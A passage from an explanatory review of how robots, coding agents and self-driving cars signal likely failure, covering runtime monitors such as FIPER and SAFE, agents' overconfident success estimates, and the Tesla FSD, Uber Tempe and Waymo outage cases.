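In one of the suites with altered objects, the robot succeeded in 97.8% of runs, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar object would have been wrong almost every time. Changing an object's colour may greatly alter the camera image without altering the movement needed to grasp it. A robot also receives new images as it moves, so it can sometimes recover from a brief deviation.

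*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) argues that several unfamiliar observations in a row are more dangerous than one, because errors in the robot's movements can build on one another. Uncertain movements also occur in successful runs, so they are not a reliable sign of failure on their own. The paper's monitor, FIPER, therefore raises an alarm only when both the unfamiliarity of recent observations and the entropy of the planned movements are high. The table shows averages over five tasks, with detection time as a percentage of the time limit.

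| Alarm when | Failures detected | False alarms | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are high, less sensitive thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47 |
| Both are high, more sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30 |
| Either is high, more sensitive thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2 |

The last rule catches every failure almost immediately, but only because it stops nearly every run. With the middle rule, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on a physical robot folding a rope into a pretzel shape and 0.96 on one pushing a chair.

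Unfamiliarity can still be a good signal when it coincides with failure. Lee and Har also trained a physical arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Over 30 successes and 20 failures, a detector of unfamiliar features had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for their method of changing the weights and 0.803 for sampling. They suggest that unfamiliarity predicts failure better when a robot has only one task. Their method needs no training, but tuning it required some failures, because they had to choose a new strength for the weight changes using 20 successful and ten failed runs.

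### Monitors trained on failures

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal features of a vision-language-action model, recorded during successful and failed runs, to detect failures in new tasks without further training. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the network's average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The researchers also marked the point at which a person would say each failed run had gone wrong, and some alarms may have come before it. In two examples from a physical arm, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its gripper, too late to prevent anything but further damage.

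The monitor in *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the robot's planned movements, measuring how large they are and how much each plan differs from the previous one. Using scores from only the first quarter of each simulated run, it had an average AUROC of 0.74 on new tasks, compared with 0.65 for SAFE. The researchers then moved both monitors, without retraining, from simulation to a physical humanoid robot. ActProbe judged 11 of 24 trials correctly and SAFE judged five correctly, while random guessing would get 12 right on average.

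### A clock that passes as a monitor

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed in *EgoOddball* that a monitor can score well without using any sensor. In many tests, a run stops when the robot succeeds but continues to the time limit when it fails. If every success takes fewer than 60 steps and every failure lasts 100, an alarm set to go off at step 60 has perfect balanced accuracy.

The researchers ran FIPER's test procedure with a clock in place of a warning score. The clock's balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four of the five tasks. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. On a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER. In a separate simulation with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

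A fairer test compares only runs still under way at the same moment. In such a test, at a quarter of the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough runs, so most of the evidence for early warning disappeared. Lee and Har's AUROC may have a similar problem, because it uses the highest score in each run, and a longer run has more chances to reach a high score. This would affect all the signals they compared, so it casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on the ranking.

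### Software agents' estimates of success

For a software agent, the simplest warning signal is its own estimate of whether it will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues collected such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). One copy of a model did the task, and another estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. The table gives the estimates' AUROC at each stage.

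| Model | Tasks solved | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

All three models' estimates were slightly better before the work than after it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that finished code looks plausible and distracts from the difficulty of the task. After seeing the code, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, although it had solved only 22% of the tasks.

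Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through. Its confidence fell at least as much on tasks it went on to solve as on tasks it failed, so stopping the agent when its confidence dropped would have ended many runs that were going to succeed.

Asking the second copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates about equally for correct and incorrect code, so it improved calibration but not discrimination. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on incorrect code, but the difference was not statistically significant.

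A larger study also found little consistent improvement as models worked through a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 programming tasks. Only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They got better at telling successes from failures at first, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve. They then got worse, as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. These results, like the weak discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues found in agents, come from models that newer ones have replaced.

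Training can improve these warnings. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on the outcomes of recorded tasks, which raised the AUROC of its confidence at each step from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and could predict this from the first step. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

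A signal can have a high AUROC even if it detects nothing during the run. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at an easy task and 10 of 100 attempts at a hard one, a signal that is always low on the easy task and high on the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90. This signal could help decide whether to start a task, but not when to stop.

Signals from inside a model may be more informative than its stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that probes of an agent's activations were more reliable than its text on three kinds of programming task.

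### Lead time in simulation and in the world

How early a warning must come depends on what a robot can still do. *PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and place objects, counts a warning as correct only if it comes while intervention can still work. A later warning counts as a false positive even if the run fails.

Simulation is well suited to finding that moment, because researchers can restore the same state many times and try different responses. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 66 failed runs of one robot model, counting a state as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least 50%. Only 14 runs contained a recoverable state if the robot simply carried on, but 34 did if it could also use a scripted recovery, such as letting go of the object and pulling back. In other conditions the script made success less likely, so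 whether an alarm helps or harms can depend on the response that follows it.

They also calculated when stopping and starting again would save time. Even a detector that caught every failure could raise false alarms in only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs before the wasted resets cancelled out the time saved. For example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and that stopping a failure early saves 0.4 times as much time as a reset takes. The total saving is equivalent to 20 resets. If each false alarm wastes one reset, 20 false alarms among the 950 successes, or 2.1%, cancel it out. But this assumes that a failure only wastes time. If each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to ten resets, it would take 520 false alarms to cancel out the benefit.

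Simulation is less informative about how much time a warning leaves to respond, because a simulator can pause while the monitor computes, but a physical arm keeps moving. If a robot takes 20 steps a second, a warning 20 steps before a collision leaves one second. If computing the score takes 0.3 seconds and braking takes 0.5, only 0.2 seconds remain. Monitors that need several predictions per step use up more of this time. According to *SAFE*, generating ten predictions instead of one made two robot models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

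*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models on 25 recordings, with real sensor noise, of physical robots moving around people and obstacles. The study sorted warnings into actionable, too early, too late and missed, allowing for the time needed to react and brake. Qwen was the best at judging whether a scene was safe, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several set-ups. The warnings could not change the recorded movements, so the study doesn't show whether they would have prevented a collision. That would require a trial in which the robot brakes in response or a person has to intervene, which drivers have sometimes failed to do.

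## Investigations of failures in deployed systems

After a serious failure, investigators can sometimes establish what the system encountered, what it detected, whether it gave a warning and how people responded. The cases below all involve cars. They are unusually well documented because US authorities can require car makers to hand over records after crashes.

### A detector for poor visibility

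Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car using only cameras while a person behind the wheel watches the road and stays ready to take over. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it also developed a degradation detection system, meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and alert the driver, which is a form of referral.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Under Investigation by NHTSA*. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation and opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, according to two documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*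 (2026). By then there had been nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

The crashes that NHTSA reviewed happened in common conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and any alert came too late for the driver to react.

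These findings don't show whether the detector missed the glare or dust, or detected it in time but alerted the driver too late. Better training data might fix the first fault but not the second. Researchers can rewind a robot simulation to find the last moment when help would have worked, but crash investigators have to rely on the car's logs.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. The other six would presumably have happened anyway. NHTSA has concerns about both the original detector and the updated one. In March the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

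### What the regulator wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 requests, several of them about lead time. For each kind of poor visibility, Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise the problem after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it hands over control. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped truck 150 metres away in a dust cloud would reach the truck in five seconds. If recognition took two seconds and the alert another 1.5, the driver would have 1.5 seconds left.

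NHTSA also asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector. It asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, including any resulting increase in missed detections.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why. Tesla may have done so because most alerts were needless, and drivers who get many false alarms may learn to ignore them. But a silent yellow message is easier to miss when the danger is real. Changing the alert's color and sound would not change the detector's AUROC.

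Drivers also need to know that they may have to act. According to NHTSA, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla must say whether each statement implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believed the claim about whiteout conditions would have little reason to prepare for an alert in fog.

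### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Little of Tesla's side is public. The company did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when the investigation opened and did not immediately respond when NHTSA escalated it, as Transport Topics reported. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers marked parts of its first response to NHTSA. A later response is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

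Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare. Even if that is right, dust and fog can still hide a vehicle from the camera.

Musk has also defended the decision to drop radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He argued that no such radar existed at the time, and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information, so cameras alone would be safer. The article disputes his claim that no suitable radar existed.

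Even if Musk is right about average performance, radar could serve as the kind of fallback that Guo and colleagues suggested, whereas a car with only cameras relies on the driver as its fallback.

The regulator has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but the document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of its contents.

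Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the details of each crash, the alert thresholds, false detections and the radar document. NHTSA doesn't seem to have published any conclusions since then. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, or the regulator can close the case without one.

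### A changing classification in Tempe

An older crash shows that a system can produce signs of uncertainty without using them. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. In a 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed how the software classified her in the last seconds before the crash.

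| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

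The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay braking for one second, because false alarms could cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's safety practices.

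The changing labels were a warning signal, but nobody had designed the system to respond to them. They resemble disagreement within an ensemble, except that a single system gave the conflicting answers in sequence. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and would have needed about 29 metres to stop under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared. At 2.6 seconds before impact, after the label had already changed several times, the car was still about 50 metres from the point of collision.

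This signal is easy to pick out in hindsight. Labels may also flicker for bushes, shadows and plastic bags, and a car that braked hard every time could endanger the traffic behind it. The crash record doesn't show how often labels flickered for harmless objects like these. But the car could have eased off the accelerator instead. That does much less harm than an emergency stop when the alarm is false, so by the cost rule for abstention it is worth doing at a much lower probability of danger. Keeping the object's earlier positions would not have required any braking for false alarms.

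### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to alert, so they send queries to people elsewhere. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding.

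Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Their requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

The warning signal seems to have worked as intended, because the cars detected an unusual situation and requested confirmation before acting, but they caused trouble while they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes images of cars that appeared to have stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some of them blocking other Waymo cars. He writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that can reach a safe state without help.

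Smith also speculates that companies may be poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. If one car is blocking another, for example, answering the blocked car's request first doesn't help. He points out that an outage that took down wireless communications would have left the cars with no remote help. Waymo's account suggests that the requests got through, but it doesn't give the number of requests, how long the cars waited or how many people were answering.

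### When abstentions come together

The requests arrived together because they had the same cause. This is correlated abstention, in which many systems, or many copies of one system, decline to act at the same time for the same reason. It undermines any plan that bases the number of reviewers on the average referral rate.

Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends about one request an hour, so the assistants receive about 13 requests a minute and can handle 20. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in only about 3% of minutes, and the resulting short queues soon clear.

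During a power cut, each of the 800 cars sends a request after every ten minutes of driving. At first 80 requests arrive each minute, and a queue forms. Cars stop while they wait and send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 200 cars are still moving. Those cars send 20 requests a minute, which matches the rate at which requests are answered. The other 600 cars each wait about half an hour for an answer that takes one minute to give.

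Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave half the fleet stationary. Nearly eliminating the queue would take about 75 assistants, only about 13 of whom would be busy on an ordinary day.

The queue also affects when a referral is worthwhile. On a normal day, one more request from a car in moving traffic takes a minute of somebody's time. During the outage, it could leave the car blocking a lane for half an hour and delay a fire engine. A threshold that is sensible on most days can therefore trigger far too many referrals in an emergency.

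Raising the threshold as the queue grows would keep more cars moving, but they would act alone more often just when conditions were least familiar. A better remedy is to answer the shared part of their questions together. If hundreds of cars are unsure because the power is out, one reliable message about the outage can resolve that part for all of them, though not local details such as whether the van on a car's left is about to move. Waymo plans something similar, with updates that inform its cars about regional outages so that they can cross "more decisively".

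Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. That experience could not show how the checks would perform with a larger fleet and a larger outage. But the danger was foreseeable, since Smith and Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants, and in late 2024 a US government advisory committee recommended planning for emergencies of this kind.

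The same thing could happen in the hospital described earlier, which can review 50 scans in every 1,000. If a new scanner produces slightly different images, a detector of unfamiliar inputs might flag 600 of them in one morning. A more sensitive detector would flag even more. Reviewing only the 50 highest-scoring scans would keep the workload constant but leave the other 550 flagged scans unchecked.

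Tesla's arrangement avoids this problem because every car has its own driver. If a fog bank triggers alerts in 1,000 cars, there are 1,000 drivers to respond. But those drivers have only seconds to react and may not be paying attention, whereas a remote assistant is at least waiting for requests.

### Successful warnings leave few records

Case reports start from failures, so they can't show how often warnings worked. If a driver gets an alert, brakes and continues home, there is no crash to investigate. The made-up example below compares two detectors. For simplicity, it assumes that a timely warning always prevents a crash and that every dangerous episode without a timely warning ends in one.

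| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous episodes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Timely warnings | 990 | 0 |
| Crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes with a timely warning | 0 | 0 |

An investigator could see the same ten crashes, all without a timely warning, whether a detector catches 99% of dangerous episodes or none. The nine Tesla crashes are therefore good evidence that the detector can fail in common conditions, but its detection rate can't be calculated from them.

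Even the record of failures is incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The count also depends on how a relevant crash is defined. NHTSA includes any crash in poor visibility where FSD was engaged at some point in the previous 15 seconds. If it counted only crashes with FSD engaged at the moment of impact, it would miss those where the system handed over control one second earlier.

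Some of the missing information may exist in Tesla's records. NHTSA has asked for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, which would help turn crash counts into rates. Miles driven in fog or glare would be more useful, because a detector could appear to work well just because it was used mostly in clear weather.

The letter also asks how much each update was expected to reduce the crash rate and how much it actually did. Tesla could test the actual effect by giving an update to a randomly chosen half of the cars first, then comparing crash rates in similar conditions. This seems feasible because Tesla distributes such updates by software, although serious crashes might be too rare to show a difference quickly. Counting the alerts that drivers responded to would not measure the effect, since some of those drivers had probably already noticed the fog and would have braked anyway.

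Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is a rare published count of successes, but it doesn't separate the crossings where a car asked staff for confirmation from those where it went ahead alone. It also doesn't show how often staff refused a request, which would help to determine whether the checks were worthwhile. If staff approved every request, the checks delayed traffic without preventing any errors. The delays might have been justified if staff stopped even a few cars from pulling out in front of an ambulance.
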